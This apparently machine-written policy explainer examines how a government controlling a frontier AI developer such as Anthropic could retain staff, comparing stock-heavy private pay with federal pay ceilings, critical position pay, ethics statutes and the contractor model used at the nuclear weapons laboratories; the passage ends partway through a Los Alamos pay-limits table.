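# Keeping compensation competitive for staff of a government-controlled AI developer

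## What AI researchers are paid and what state control would change

A government-controlled AI developer is a company or laboratory that builds the most capable AI models and whose management answers to a state through ownership, legal control or contract. As of early December 2026, the United States has none, because every leading American developer is in private hands. A government that took one over would also take on its payroll. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the average employee costs more than a million dollars a year, mostly in company shares, while US law caps ordinary federal salaries far lower. The government would have to decide fairly quickly what to offer the people it most needs to keep.

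State control of AI developers is a live issue because of a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation in September, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, although a California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*). The dispute has been accompanied by talk of nationalizing the leading developers, but so far no one has acted on it.

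A government could buy every Anthropic share that trades on the Nasdaq and still not control the company. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share listing, a company belonging to the seven founders casts 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose trustees have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. To take control, a government would need a statute, an emergency order or the founders' consent, and its choice would strongly influence who employs the staff afterwards.

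### Who would employ the staff

The state could absorb the laboratory into an agency and make its researchers federal employees. Congress would then set their pay by statute, and the agency would have no shares to give them. Federal conflict-of-interest law would also generally bar them from working on matters that affect any company whose shares they still own, which would be a problem for researchers whose savings are in AI stock.

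A government can instead own the laboratory and pay a company, university or nonprofit to operate it. The researchers then work for the contractor, so the civil service pay scale does not bind them directly. They still cannot receive equity in the laboratory, because nobody can buy shares in it. If the contractor has shares, their price depends more on its fees and other business than on the value of the models.

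The company could instead remain the employer. The state might own all of it, own a majority alongside private shareholders, or own nothing and direct its management through law or contract. Employment contracts continue as before, and the shares may continue to exist too. Their value would then depend on the state's plans for the company, especially whether it still intends the company to make a profit.

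### The parts of a pay package

Salary is the smaller part of AI researchers' pay, but it is still high. Anthropic has advertised base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for staff software engineers, a senior grade, according to Fore in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. At OpenAI, salaries for many roles start above $200,000, as Fore (2026) reported in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*.

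The rest is mostly stock-based compensation, meaning shares or rights to shares, and it comes in two main forms. A stock option lets the employee buy a share later at a price the company fixes on the day of the award, so the option is worth whatever the share has gained since. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share for free. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, used the company's registration forms to count about 1.8 billion options held by Anthropic employees, at an average purchase price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other awards. Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 in November 2026, which made the average option worth about $80.

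Shares vest, meaning that they become the employee's own in instalments, commonly over four years. An employee who leaves normally loses any shares that have not yet vested, which gives people a continuing reason to stay. The stock units of Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who serve as Anthropic's chief executive and president, vest every quarter for several years after the listing, provided they are still at the company, according to *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026).

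Vested shares can still be hard to turn into money. A private company has no public market for its stock, so from time to time it may arrange a tender offer, in which investors or the company buy a limited number of shares from staff at a set price. A public listing makes selling easier, though staff may have to sell in stages. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* that Anthropic's non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and that another 35% becomes eligible after the company reports its 2026 earnings, which leaves more than half for later.

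A retention payment is a simpler arrangement in which the employer promises an employee money for staying until a set date, whatever the firm's results. It does not depend on a share price, so an employer with no shares can use it, and a state-owned one could too.

### What the developers spend

Anthropic's prospectus gives the best look at an AI payroll that anyone outside the companies has had. The company reported $1.7 billion in employee compensation expense for the third quarter of 2026, which Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, worked out at $106,920 per employee per month. The stock portion was $1.07 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). If all of that sits inside the $1.7 billion, and if one divides by the roughly 5,300 people Anthropic employed at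 the end of September, the sums come out like this:

| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Whole company, one quarter | Per employee, per month | Per employee, at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compensation | $1.70 billion | $106,900 | $1.28 million |
| Stock | $1.07 billion | $67,300 | $0.81 million |
| Salary, benefits and the rest | $0.63 billion | $39,600 | $0.48 million |

So stock makes up about 63% of the total. The per-head figures are probably somewhat low, because Anthropic has been hiring quickly and had fewer than 5,300 people for much of the quarter. A bigger reason to suspect an undercount is that, under US accounting rules, companies generally don't record an expense for an award that vests only on a public listing until the listing happens. The founders' stock units had this condition. If many ordinary employees held units on the same terms, the third-quarter expense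 leaves out a good part of what they were earning, and a catch-up charge would appear in the fourth quarter.

OpenAI's stock-based compensation was higher still, averaging $1.5 million per employee across a workforce of about 4,000 in 2025, a figure Fore took from the *Wall Street Journal*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* adds that the figure is based on projections for the year and is about 34 times what major technology companies typically paid before going public. OpenAI expected its compensation costs to keep rising by $3 billion a year through 2030.

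These bills look very different as a share of revenue. OpenAI's stock compensation came to 46.2% of its 2025 revenue, against an average of around 6% for 18 technology companies in the year before each listed. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), which puts its stock expense at about 6% of revenue as well. Anthropic's share is that low because its revenue has grown faster than its payroll, not because its pay is ordinary. The ratio matters to a government because a developer with that much revenue can fund such a payroll from its own sales, while one that the state had turned away from commercial work could not.

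The Decoder reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top people packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and hired more than 20 OpenAI employees. Meta has disputed some of the reported figures, and nobody outside the negotiations can check them. Kabir notes that the researcher with the largest package, reportedly worth more than $1 billion, left Meta in September 2026 after one year. Awards of that size normally vest over several years, so the researcher probably gave up most of it.

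The billion-dollar offers concern only a handful of people, so Tim Tully's figures are a better guide to pay for typical senior researchers. Tully, a partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, told Fortune that stock grants for research scientists at a late-stage startup can range from $2 million to $4 million. A state would need to consider figures like these for a few hundred people.

### Why the expense and the fortune differ

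Anthropic's stock expense is $0.81 million per employee a year, a little over half of OpenAI's. Fore reported that Anthropic's staff held an estimated $232 billion in shares and options at the listing price, or about $44 million each. Holdings that large could not have built up at the annual rate, because the two figures measure different things.

Suppose a company grants an employee 40,000 stock units when it values its shares at $10, so the grant is worth $400,000. If the units vest over four years, the company records an expense of $100,000 a year, whatever happens to the share price. If the price then rises to $83, the units are worth $3.32 million, and $830,000 worth vest each year. An employee who left halfway through the four years would give up $1.66 million, although the company would have had only $200,000 of expense left to record.

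That last figure is the one an employer has to beat or replace. A takeover budget based on the company's reported personnel costs will be far too low if the share price has risen, and too high if it has collapsed.

The Amodeis' pay shows how wide the gap between the reported value of equity and its market value can get. In 2025 each received a salary of $654,167, plus stock and options that Anthropic valued in its filing at about $13 million. Gerut calculated that those awards would be worth about $330 million if the market valued the company at $2 trillion. At the $1.5 trillion implied by the listing price, they would be worth roughly $250 million, about nineteen times the figure in the pay table.

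The $44 million average is not inflated by the founders' holdings. Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, gives it as the average for non-founder staff, and the reported totals are consistent with that. Seven founders at roughly $19.9 billion each hold about $139 billion. Adding the staff's $232 billion gives $371 billion at $83 a share. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, that becomes $434 billion, close to the $433 billion that Fore reports for employees and founders together. The shares fell to about $88 within days, which by the same scaling reduced that wealth by about $40 billion. Fore's own estimate that about $350 billion remained implies a larger loss.

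The staff total is also consistent with the count of awards. At $83 a share, 1.8 billion options with an average gain of $80 come to $144 billion, and 1.1 billion other awards come to $91 billion, for a total of $235 billion. Counts like these normally include unvested awards, and some awards may belong to people who have already left. So the $44 million combines money employees could keep if they left with money they would forfeit. The published totals do not separate the two, although that split would be the most useful information for estimating what it would cost to retain anyone.

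The average is a poor guide to the typical holding anyway. The investment firm Hill estimated that 598 non-founder employees held at least $100 million each, and that up to 2,800 held more than $10 million. CNBC counted at least 400 in the top group, so these are rough estimates. If Hill's numbers are right, about 2,500 of the 5,300 employees hold less than $10 million each, and the median is close to $10 million, less than a quarter of the mean. Those 2,500 own at most $25 billion of the $232 billion total. Most of the rest belongs to people who joined early, when the shares were cheap.

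The two groups would respond differently to a takeover. Someone with $100 million in vested stock does not need next year's grant, and no plausible government salary will matter much to them. Someone who joined in the summer of 2026 may have almost nothing vested and a great deal still to come. A pay plan designed for the $44 million employee would suit very few actual employees.

### What state control does to the shares

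Most of an AI researcher's pay is a claim on the company's future value. A government that takes control of the company also takes control of that value, and may want the company for reasons that have little to do with profit.

If the state buys the whole company, employees' shares turn into cash. The US Constitution requires just compensation for property the government takes, so employees with vested stock would be paid, and early hires could receive enormous sums. They would then have no further stock payout to stay for. Unvested awards would need separate treatment, since cancelling them would remove most of the pay that recent hires had joined for. After the purchase, the company would have no stock to offer new hires.

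A company that stays on the stock market under state direction is harder to predict. Its shares would fall if investors expected the government to restrict sales to customers, cap profits or shift its computers to defense work. They could also rise if control came with guaranteed contracts or protection from competitors. A fall would be most likely to leave recent hires with worthless options, and they have had the least time to profit from them. If the price halved from $83 to $41.50, an early employee with options at $2.91 would still gain more than $38 on each one, while a recent hire whose options have a purchase price of $83 would have nothing unless the price recovered. The price could move before any takeover, because shares trade on expectations and a credible rumor could be enough.

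Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is reportedly concerned that such large financial incentives make it harder to keep employees who are committed to the mission, according to Fore. The company reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for the sake of safety and its stock fell to zero as a result. Fore quotes one candidate who admitted answering, "no, I would not be happy". Anthropic still pays this much because competition for staff is, according to its filing, "exceptionally intense".

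The pay needed to keep an employee depends on the best job they could take elsewhere. If the state took over one developer and the others stayed private, those jobs would still come with shares. The state could try to match the shares in cash. But a private company spends no cash when it grants stock, because the other shareholders bear the cost as their share of the company shrinks. The state would have to budget for the same amounts publicly every year. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, that comes to about $4.3 billion a year on top of salaries. The cash would match only the value of the awards on the day they were granted, with no chance of a gain like the nineteenfold rise in the Amodeis' 2025 awards by the time of the listing.

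## The case for federal employment with special pay authorities

The most direct option for a government that has taken over an AI developer is to hire the researchers as federal employees. They would join an agency, take the federal oath, and answer to officials whom the president appoints and Congress can question. Hardly anyone has argued for doing this with a frontier laboratory. But several people have argued for bringing AI experts into government, and the Trump administration has spent a year trying to do so, which provides at least some evidence about whom federal pay can attract.

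### Why hire them directly

Once a state controls the models, much of the staff's work starts to look like government work, such as deciding who may use a model, what it will refuse to do, and whether a new one is safe to give to the military. Federal procurement rules already bar contractors from performing "inherently governmental functions", roughly those that exercise the government's authority or commit it to a course of action. If an agency employed the researchers itself, it would not have to work out which tasks fall under that ban on a team where the same person designs a safeguard and decides when to switch it off.

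Contractors' employees can hold security clearances too, so clearance requirements are a weaker argument for federal employment than they appear. But an agency can act somewhat faster with its own employees, because it can investigate and suspend them without going through a contractor's personnel office.

Ethics law is probably the best reason to make the staff federal employees. Criminal statutes forbid federal employees to work on matters in which they have a financial interest, or to accept outside pay for their government work, and these statutes mostly do not apply to a contractor's staff. Researchers at a state-run developer could affect the share prices of many technology companies, so a government might well want them under the stricter rules.

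Finally, agencies already have legal authority to pay above the ordinary scale, and they have orders to use it. In June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), which directs agencies to use special hiring and pay authorities to bring in technical AI staff faster. It also permits agencies to develop AI systems internally where commercial products are inadequate, but it does not address taking over a company.

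The fullest recent statement of the advocates' position is *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. They acknowledge at the outset that federal pay is a problem. The 2025 ceilings were $195,200 for ordinary staff and $250,600 for the most senior officials, compared with a median of more than $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies. They also blame recruiting difficulties on slow hiring, the low prestige of government work, and rules that push recruits to sell their technology shares.

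Their remedies are modest in scale. Congress would spend $50 million to cover a third of the salaries in a new recruitment program called the US Tech Force. A reserve of private-sector experts would work for the government for up to 130 days a year. Agencies could each hire up to 20 "Highly Qualified AI Experts" outside the normal pay range, under a power modeled on one the Pentagon has. Salvador and colleagues want these people to help agencies buy AI, use it and anticipate where it is going. A few hundred experts could plausibly do that, but running a developer with 5,300 employees is a different job. The brief deals with low pay largely by asking recruits to give up private income for only a year or two, whereas a state that had just taken over a laboratory would want its staff to stay.

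### What Tech Force has shown

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, launched Tech Force in December 2025 to recruit early-career technologists for two-year terms. It wanted 1,000 recruits by the end of March 2026. MeriTalk's *OPM Launches US Tech Force to Recruit Early Career Talent* puts expected salaries at $150,000 to $200,000. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025) gives a range of about $130,000 to $195,000, with most recruits entering at the second- or third-highest grade of the ordinary pay scale.

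It missed that date by a wide margin. According to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026), OPM had hired roughly 200 people by May, and 10 of them had started work. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said the program was "going really well", and a spokesperson said it would reach its goal.

Pay does not seem to have slowed Tech Force down. Salvador and colleagues report that it drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, though expressing interest is not the same as accepting a job. Federal officials blamed the delays on lengthy onboarding and the legal preference for veterans. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* explains that the program was already hiring under a special category, Schedule A, to avoid a default process that takes about 100 days. A takeover statute could bypass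 federal hiring by transferring a company's whole staff at once, but every later hire would still have to go through it.

The government can find several hundred early-career engineers at these salaries, but that is little evidence of whether it could hire researchers who earn seven figures. A better test would be Tech Force's effort to borrow experienced managers from companies such as OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. OPM planned for more than 100 of them. In early June, Kupor (2026) reported in *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* that the first technologist to come directly from a partner company had started.

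The federal government lost over 300,000 employees in 2025, according to Federal News Network, after the administration's efforts to shrink the workforce. Federal jobs used to offer security in exchange for lower pay, but an AI researcher considering an offer in 2026 would have reason to count less on that security.

### How the ceilings work

Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule, a scale of 15 grades with 10 steps in each. An employee's salary is the base rate for the grade and step plus a locality payment, which is a larger percentage of the base rate in expensive areas such as San Francisco.

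Base pay and locality pay together may not exceed Level IV of the Executive Schedule, the five-level pay scale for senior officials. OPM's *Rates of Basic Pay for the Executive Schedule (EX)* sets Level IV at $197,200 for 2026. In the Bay Area, where most of the leading AI developers are, the upper steps of the highest grades reach this limit, so moving from one of those steps to the next brings no raise.

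Agencies can pay some experts on a separate scale for senior-level and scientific posts. OPM's *Rates of Basic Pay for Employees in Senior-Level (SL)* gives the scale's 2026 range as $151,661 to $228,000, with the maximum set at Level II. Agencies without an OPM-certified performance appraisal system can pay no more than Level III, $209,600.

Bonuses do little to get around the salary limit, because a second limit applies to the total an employee receives in a calendar year. For most staff that limit is Level I of the Executive Schedule, $253,100. For senior and scientific staff in agencies with certified appraisal systems, it is the vice president's salary, which the Federal Register (2026) lists as $292,300. If an agency awards a researcher at the General Schedule ceiling a retention incentive worth 50% of salary, or $98,600, salary and incentive together come to $295,800. Under the $253,100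 limit, the agency can pay $55,900 of the incentive this year and must defer the remaining $42,700 to the next, when it counts against that year's limit.

Performance awards fall under the same limit and are small. An agency can give an employee up to $10,000, or $25,000 with OPM's approval. *$25,000 bonuses for top-performing feds?* (Newhouse 2026) reports that in September OPM made the larger award easier to give. The larger award is about a week's compensation at Anthropic's average rate.

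### The exceptions

Congress has created many exceptions to these ceilings over the years, usually one agency or one shortage at a time. The main ones that might matter to an AI developer are these, with amounts at 2026 rates:

| Authority | Legal basis | Ceiling | Number of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special rates for hard-to-fill occupations | 5 U.S.C. 5305 | $197,200 | No fixed number; OPM approves each schedule |
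| Recruitment and relocation incentives | 5 U.S.C. 5753 | Normally 25% of salary for each year of agreed service, up to four years; yearly total limit applies | No fixed number |
| Retention incentives | 5 U.S.C. 5754 | 25% of salary, or 50% with OPM's approval; yearly total limit applies | No fixed number |
| Critical position pay | 5 U.S.C. 5377 | $253,100, or more with written approval; $400,000 is the highest rate approved since the law passed | 800 across the government |
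| Pentagon "highly qualified experts" | 5 U.S.C. 9903 | Senior scientific pay plus extra payments, up to the vice president's salary in total | 2,500 |
| Defense research agencies' science and engineering experts | 10 U.S.C. 4092 | Mostly senior scientific pay; 150% of Level I ($379,650) for a handful of posts at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency | A separate limit for each office |
| Pentagon cyber workforce | 10 U.S.C. 1599f | Generally the limits for comparable defense posts | No fixed number |
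| Homeland Security cyber talent system | 6 U.S.C. 658 | Normally the vice president's salary, $292,300; up to $379,650 in limited cases | No fixed number |
| Financial regulators' own scales | 12 U.S.C. 1833b and each regulator's statute | Each regulator sets its own, with an eye to the others | Their whole staff |

Special rates and incentives are the tools that agencies can apply to large groups, but neither can raise a researcher's total pay above $253,100 a year unless the post also qualifies for the higher total limit. In February 2026, OPM's *Final Regulations on Recruitment and Relocation Incentives* relaxed the rules so that agencies can approve the larger recruitment and relocation payments without asking OPM first. But the yearly limit on total pay is set by statute, so the change mostly lets agencies reach the same ceiling faster.

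The Pentagon and Homeland Security systems allow higher pay, but each covers only a particular department and kind of work. A state that placed the developer inside the Defense Department could use the Pentagon's authorities from the first day. The financial regulators' pay scales are a more interesting precedent, because Congress exempted entire agencies from the General Schedule so they could compete with banks for staff. Even so, employees on those scales earn in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars and receive no stock.

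### Critical position pay

Critical position pay, which Congress created in 1990, is the most generous pay authority that any agency can request. The administration rewrote the rules for it in August 2026. After consulting the White House budget office, OPM can let an agency set a higher salary for a post that needs "expertise of an extremely high level" and is critical to an important mission. The agency may pay the higher rate only as far as necessary to recruit or keep someone exceptionally well qualified. Few people would meet that test more easily than a senior AI researcher.

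Agencies have barely used critical pay. The law allows it for up to 800 posts. OPM's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026) reports that in 2025 OPM had authorized it for 65 posts in 15 agencies, and that nine of those agencies used it, paying it to 25 people.

OPM largely attributes this to its own regulations. Under the old rules, an agency could normally pay only up to Level II. Paying up to Level I required "exceptional circumstances", and paying more than that required "rare circumstances" and the president's written approval. Nobody had defined either phrase. The new rule drops both tests, makes Level I the standard maximum, and lets OPM's director approve higher pay. In *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority*, Kupor (2026) urged agencies to make full use of the authority.

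The difficulty of getting approval is a reasonable explanation for agencies' limited use of critical pay, but it may not be the only one. Agencies must fund critical pay from their own budgets, and the new rule doesn't change that. In 2025, nobody received critical pay in 40 of the 65 positions OPM had already authorized, so something besides the approval process was holding agencies back. The 2026 count will be the first real evidence of whether the rule made a difference.

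Critical position pay authority has had one large use so far, for investment staff. In May 2026 Trump approved salaries of up to $400,000 for up to 400 critical posts (White House, *Approving Critical Position Pay Authority for National Security Investment Workforce*). The government wanted financiers, engineers and lawyers who could make deals to secure critical minerals and other supplies. Kupor wrote that no earlier administration had sought and obtained approval to exceed Level I in the 36 years since the law passed. Northey (2026), in *Trump ups ante for recruiting feds who can secure critical minerals*, doubted that even $400,000 would easily draw people from Wall Street. That doubt is stronger for AI researchers, who are giving up more.

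Neither the statute nor the August rule sets a dollar limit on what OPM's director may approve above Level I. An agency has to supply market data on comparable private jobs, evidence that it cannot recruit at lower rates, and proof that the candidate is exceptional. A state-run AI developer could easily produce all of this. In principle, a researcher could receive a million-dollar federal salary under existing law, and the obstacles would be the number of posts, the budget and what politicians were willing to approve.

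### Shares and outside pay

Two criminal statutes can make it harder for an AI researcher with existing wealth to take a federal job. One of them, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, forbids an employee to take part in any government matter that would affect their financial interests. Those interests include shares held by a spouse or minor child, and the interests of an outside employer or a company with which the employee has arranged a future job. The employee can comply by staying out of the matter (recusal) or by selling the shares. An official can also grant a waiver if the stake is too small to be a concern, and ethics regulations exempt minor holdings, such as up to $15,000 of stock in a listed company for most specific matters.

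Recusal works when a conflict affects only a small part of someone's job. An engineer who owns Google shares can modernize a benefits website and leave the cloud contract to a colleague. At a state-run developer, most major decisions about what to build or release would affect Google, Nvidia and the other AI companies, and a researcher who stayed out of all those decisions would have very little left to do. Selling is therefore the realistic option for anyone with large holdings in the industry, which includes nearly everyone at Anthropic.

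Federal employees who must sell assets to comply with conflict-of-interest rules can defer capital gains tax if they obtain a certificate of divestiture from the Office of Government Ethics and put the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days of the sale. For example, a researcher who sold $10 million of vested AI stock that cost $1 million would normally owe about $2.1 million in federal tax, at a combined rate of 23.8%, and the certificate would defer all of it. The employee must obtain the certificate before the sale, and it does not cover the income tax due when stock units vest or when an employee exercises ordinary stock options. It also does not lift restrictions on selling, and Anthropic's staff still cannot sell more than half of their stock.

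Section 209 makes it a crime for a federal employee to accept a salary supplement for government work from anyone except the United States, and a crime to pay such a supplement. A foundation that topped up the researchers' federal salaries would be committing an offense, as would the researchers who took the money.

In early 2026 the administration approved one way around this for Tech Force managers, who take unpaid leave from their companies and become full-time federal employees. Kupor (2026), in *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, argued that shares earned in earlier years are not payment for government service just because they vest during it, and that asking recruits to forfeit them would be unworkable. The Justice Department agreed in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), which considers a hypothetical employee of a large listed company who received stock units in December 2024, vesting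 quarterly over three years, and joined an agency for 12 months in January 2026. The legal test is whether there is an "intentional, direct link" between the shares and the government job. The department found none, chiefly because the company had set the amounts and dates long before the employee joined the agency, and because its employees also keep vesting on other kinds of leave.

The opinion rests on assumptions, most of which would not hold after a takeover. OPM asked the Justice Department to assume that the employee would be recused from anything affecting the company, would work on discrete technology projects without making policy, and would come from a firm with many other customers. If the government took control of Anthropic, left some shares in private hands, moved the researchers into an agency and let their old stock units keep vesting, recusal would be impossible because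 their daily work would be the company's business. The department also declined to address executives' packages or stock units at start-ups, and warned that new grants made during government service could be unlawful.

Ethics lawyers were uneasy even about the Tech Force version. In Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026), Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, said of section 208, "That's where the danger is." He said an adviser on AI who held AI stock would have been "a no-go" in that White House. At the launch, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025), Kupor had said that the managers would not have to sell their stock, and that OPM had examined the conflicts and did not expect them to keep people away. Both positions can be right if the managers stay on projects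 far removed from their employers' business, but Painter's objection is much harder to answer when the project is a frontier model.

A researcher on leave from a company such as Google would have a conflict of interest over that company's business even after selling all their shares in it. The Office of Government Ethics' *Letter to an Agency Counsel dated August 17, 1979* (1979) concluded, with the Justice Department's agreement, that a leave-of-absence agreement is itself an arrangement for future employment under section 208.

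Temporary staff get somewhat easier terms. "Special government employees", who serve 130 days a year or less, are exempt from section 209 and can keep an outside salary, but section 208 still applies to them. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow people from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers and share the cost of their pay. It does not cover ordinary companies, but a Pentagon exchange program does, and Salvador and colleagues would extend that program to AI jobs across the government. These arrangements would suit a visiting expert who checks the developer's safety testing for a few months, but not the people who train its models.

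A complete buyout would remove a large part of the problem by turning Anthropic shares into cash. Section 209 would not stop the government from paying for unvested awards as well, because money from the Treasury is not an outside supplement. But it would forbid the former owners from funding payments that depended on researchers staying in their government jobs. The government would have to fund any retention payments itself, within the limits on federal pay unless Congress lifted them.

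### Moving one researcher onto the federal payroll

Consider an Anthropic employee on the company's mean compensation of about $1.28 million a year, of which $0.81 million is stock. The existing authorities offer this person the following:

| Route | Most the employee could receive in a year | Share of current compensation |
|---|---|---|
| General Schedule salary at the ceiling | $197,200 | 15% |
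| The same, with bonuses up to the yearly limit | $253,100 | 20% |
| Senior scientific post with bonuses, in a certified agency | $292,300 | 23% |
| Critical position pay at the highest rate approved since 1990 | $400,000 | 31% |

The best realistic offer, $400,000 in critical pay, could roughly replace this employee's salary. The $480,000 that is not stock includes benefits and other costs that don't appear in a paycheck, while federal benefits would come on top of the $400,000. The remaining gap is about $880,000 a year, nearly all of it stock. Over a four-year vesting period, that gap adds up to about $3.5 million, before counting any rise in the share price.

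Very few people could receive this offer. If agencies fill all 400 investment posts and keep the 65 earlier authorizations, 335 critical posts remain for the rest of the government. Giving all of them to the developer would cover 6% of Anthropic's staff. That might be enough for the few hundred senior researchers a state would most want to keep, though $400,000 also falls furthest short for them. Paying all 335 the company's mean of $1.28 million would cost about $430 million a year, which is small compared with what the developers spend on staff, but each person would earn more than three times the president's $400,000 salary. The other 94% of the staff would depend on the lower rows of the table, or on a departmental system such as the Pentagon's.

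Critical pay also does little to retain people. The agency reviews it every year and can reduce or end it, and an employee who was notified of this cannot appeal. Agencies may ask for a service agreement, but Kupor explains that someone who breaks it loses only future critical pay and does not have to repay any. A federal researcher who resigns gives up only future salary, while an Anthropic employee also gives up unvested shares that may have multiplied in value. Adding a retention incentive would not help, because a $400,000 salary already exceeds the yearly limit on total pay. The agency would have to defer the incentive, under the usual rules until after the employee had left federal service.

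## The case for employing staff through a contractor, as national laboratories do

A government that owned an AI developer could employ the researchers through a contractor instead of putting them on the federal payroll. The United States already does this with the people who design its nuclear weapons. They work for the contractors that operate the weapons laboratories, so civil service pay limits don't apply to them, although some other limits do.

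### Who runs the weapons laboratories

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an Energy Department agency, oversees the department's three nuclear weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Each has a different operator.

The government owns Los Alamos, but Triad National Security manages and operates it, according to NNSA's *FY 2023 Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan*. Triad is a nonprofit partnership of the University of California, Texas A&M University and the research organization Battelle, the American Institute of Physics reported when Triad won the contract in 2018. At Livermore, the University of California works with the engineering company Bechtel and several nuclear contractors, according to UC Davis' *Ph.D. Alumna to Lead Livermore Lab*. A Honeywell subsidiary took over Sandia in 2017. A laboratory's director can also be an executive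 of the contractor. ANS's *Kim Budil selected as director of Lawrence Livermore Lab* (2021) notes that Budil would also be president of the company that runs Livermore.

Under the published Los Alamos contract, for example, NNSA provides the money and sets the goals, while the contractor, Triad, hires, manages and pays the staff. NNSA grades Triad's performance each year, and the grade determines part of Triad's fee. In the first year after the initial five-year term, Triad earned $47.2 million of a possible $49.7 million, on work that NNSA expected to cost $2.18 billion.

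The government can also replace the operator without replacing the staff. When Triad took over in 2018, the contract required it to give existing employees first refusal on the jobs it planned to keep, apart from the most senior ones. People who stayed in the same job kept their base salary and length of service.

### Why this might suit an AI developer

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, with multiyear contracts for leading AI and cloud companies. It did not specify who would employ the AI researchers or what they would earn. The contractor model dates back to the Manhattan Project, when the University of California ran Los Alamos for the Army.

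Jennifer Gaudioso, who directs Sandia's computing research center, argued for a larger role for the existing laboratories in testimony to Congress in June 2024. According to Sandia Lab News (2024), she said the laboratories are well placed to shape AI because they have supercomputers and data, and the scientists who produce the data know how to prepare it. Her argument supports doing more AI research at places like Sandia, but it doesn't show that the government should run a company like Anthropic in the same way.

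Using a contractor would appeal to a government that had just taken over a frontier developer mainly because it would offer continuity. The government could buy the models and computers, then pay the company, or a new nonprofit with the same managers, to run them. Researchers would keep their colleagues, managers and probably their salaries. Recruits would avoid the slow federal hiring process.

The employer could also set most people's pay without an official's approval. The Department of Energy's *Compensation for personal services*, the rule for its laboratories, generally leaves individual pay to the contractor's judgment, within policies and budgets that the department has approved. The department's contracting officer, who manages the contract, has to approve individual packages only above a threshold set for each laboratory. Critical position pay, by contrast, requires OPM's approval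 for each post.

Contractors' employees have designed American nuclear weapons for about eighty years, so the government would struggle to argue that it can trust only civil servants to train AI models. Federal officials would still have to make some decisions. NNSA has a field office at Los Alamos to oversee the contractor, and an AI laboratory would need something similar. The officials in that office would have to understand frontier models well enough to overrule the people who build them, and the government would have to recruit them on federal pay. The contractor model might limit the federal pay problem to a few dozen jobs, though these would be very hard to fill.

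A contractor's staff could probably keep large holdings in Google or Nvidia, because the federal ethics statutes mostly don't cover contractor employees. That would make recruitment easier, but it would also create conflicts of interest, because staff would be making decisions that affect the value of their own shares. The government would have to write its own restrictions into the contract, and strict ones would undo some of the recruitment benefit.

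### How the Energy Department controls laboratory pay

The Los Alamos contract requires Triad to keep "a competitive position in the applicable labor markets", within available funds. By October 1 each year, Triad sends NNSA a plan for raising pay. The plan uses salary surveys to compare average pay at the laboratory with the market average, and can include other evidence, such as how many people are leaving and how many candidates accept offers. Triad can usually go ahead without formal approval if the increase is no larger than the forecast in a recognized survey and doesn't put the laboratory's average pay above the market average. A larger increase needs the contracting officer's approval.

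In principle, an AI laboratory could use this process to justify very high pay, depending on which employers the surveys covered and whether they counted stock. The Los Alamos plan compares average pay and, where applicable, total cash compensation. A survey of cash pay would miss most of what a company like Anthropic offers, even if it covered only AI developers, so the government would have to write a different benchmark into the contract from the start.

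Tighter limits apply to payments on top of salary. NNSA's *Modification No. P00195* (2025), a revision of the Los Alamos contract, raised the limit on incentive pay from 2% of base payroll to 3%. After that change, the main limits on reimbursement are these:

| Kind of pay | Limit at Los Alamos |
|---|---|
| Base salary | No higher than the director's approved salary; amounts above the range for the job need approval |
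| Incentive pay | A pool of up to 3.0% of the previous year's base payroll |
| Retention pay for critical or high-demand skills | A pool of up to 2.5% of the previous year's base payroll |
| Hiring bonus | 20% of base pay or $25,000, whichever is less |
| Performance awards | A pool of up to 0.15% of base payroll |
| Benefits | May trigger a corrective plan if worth over 5% more than the average at comparable employers |

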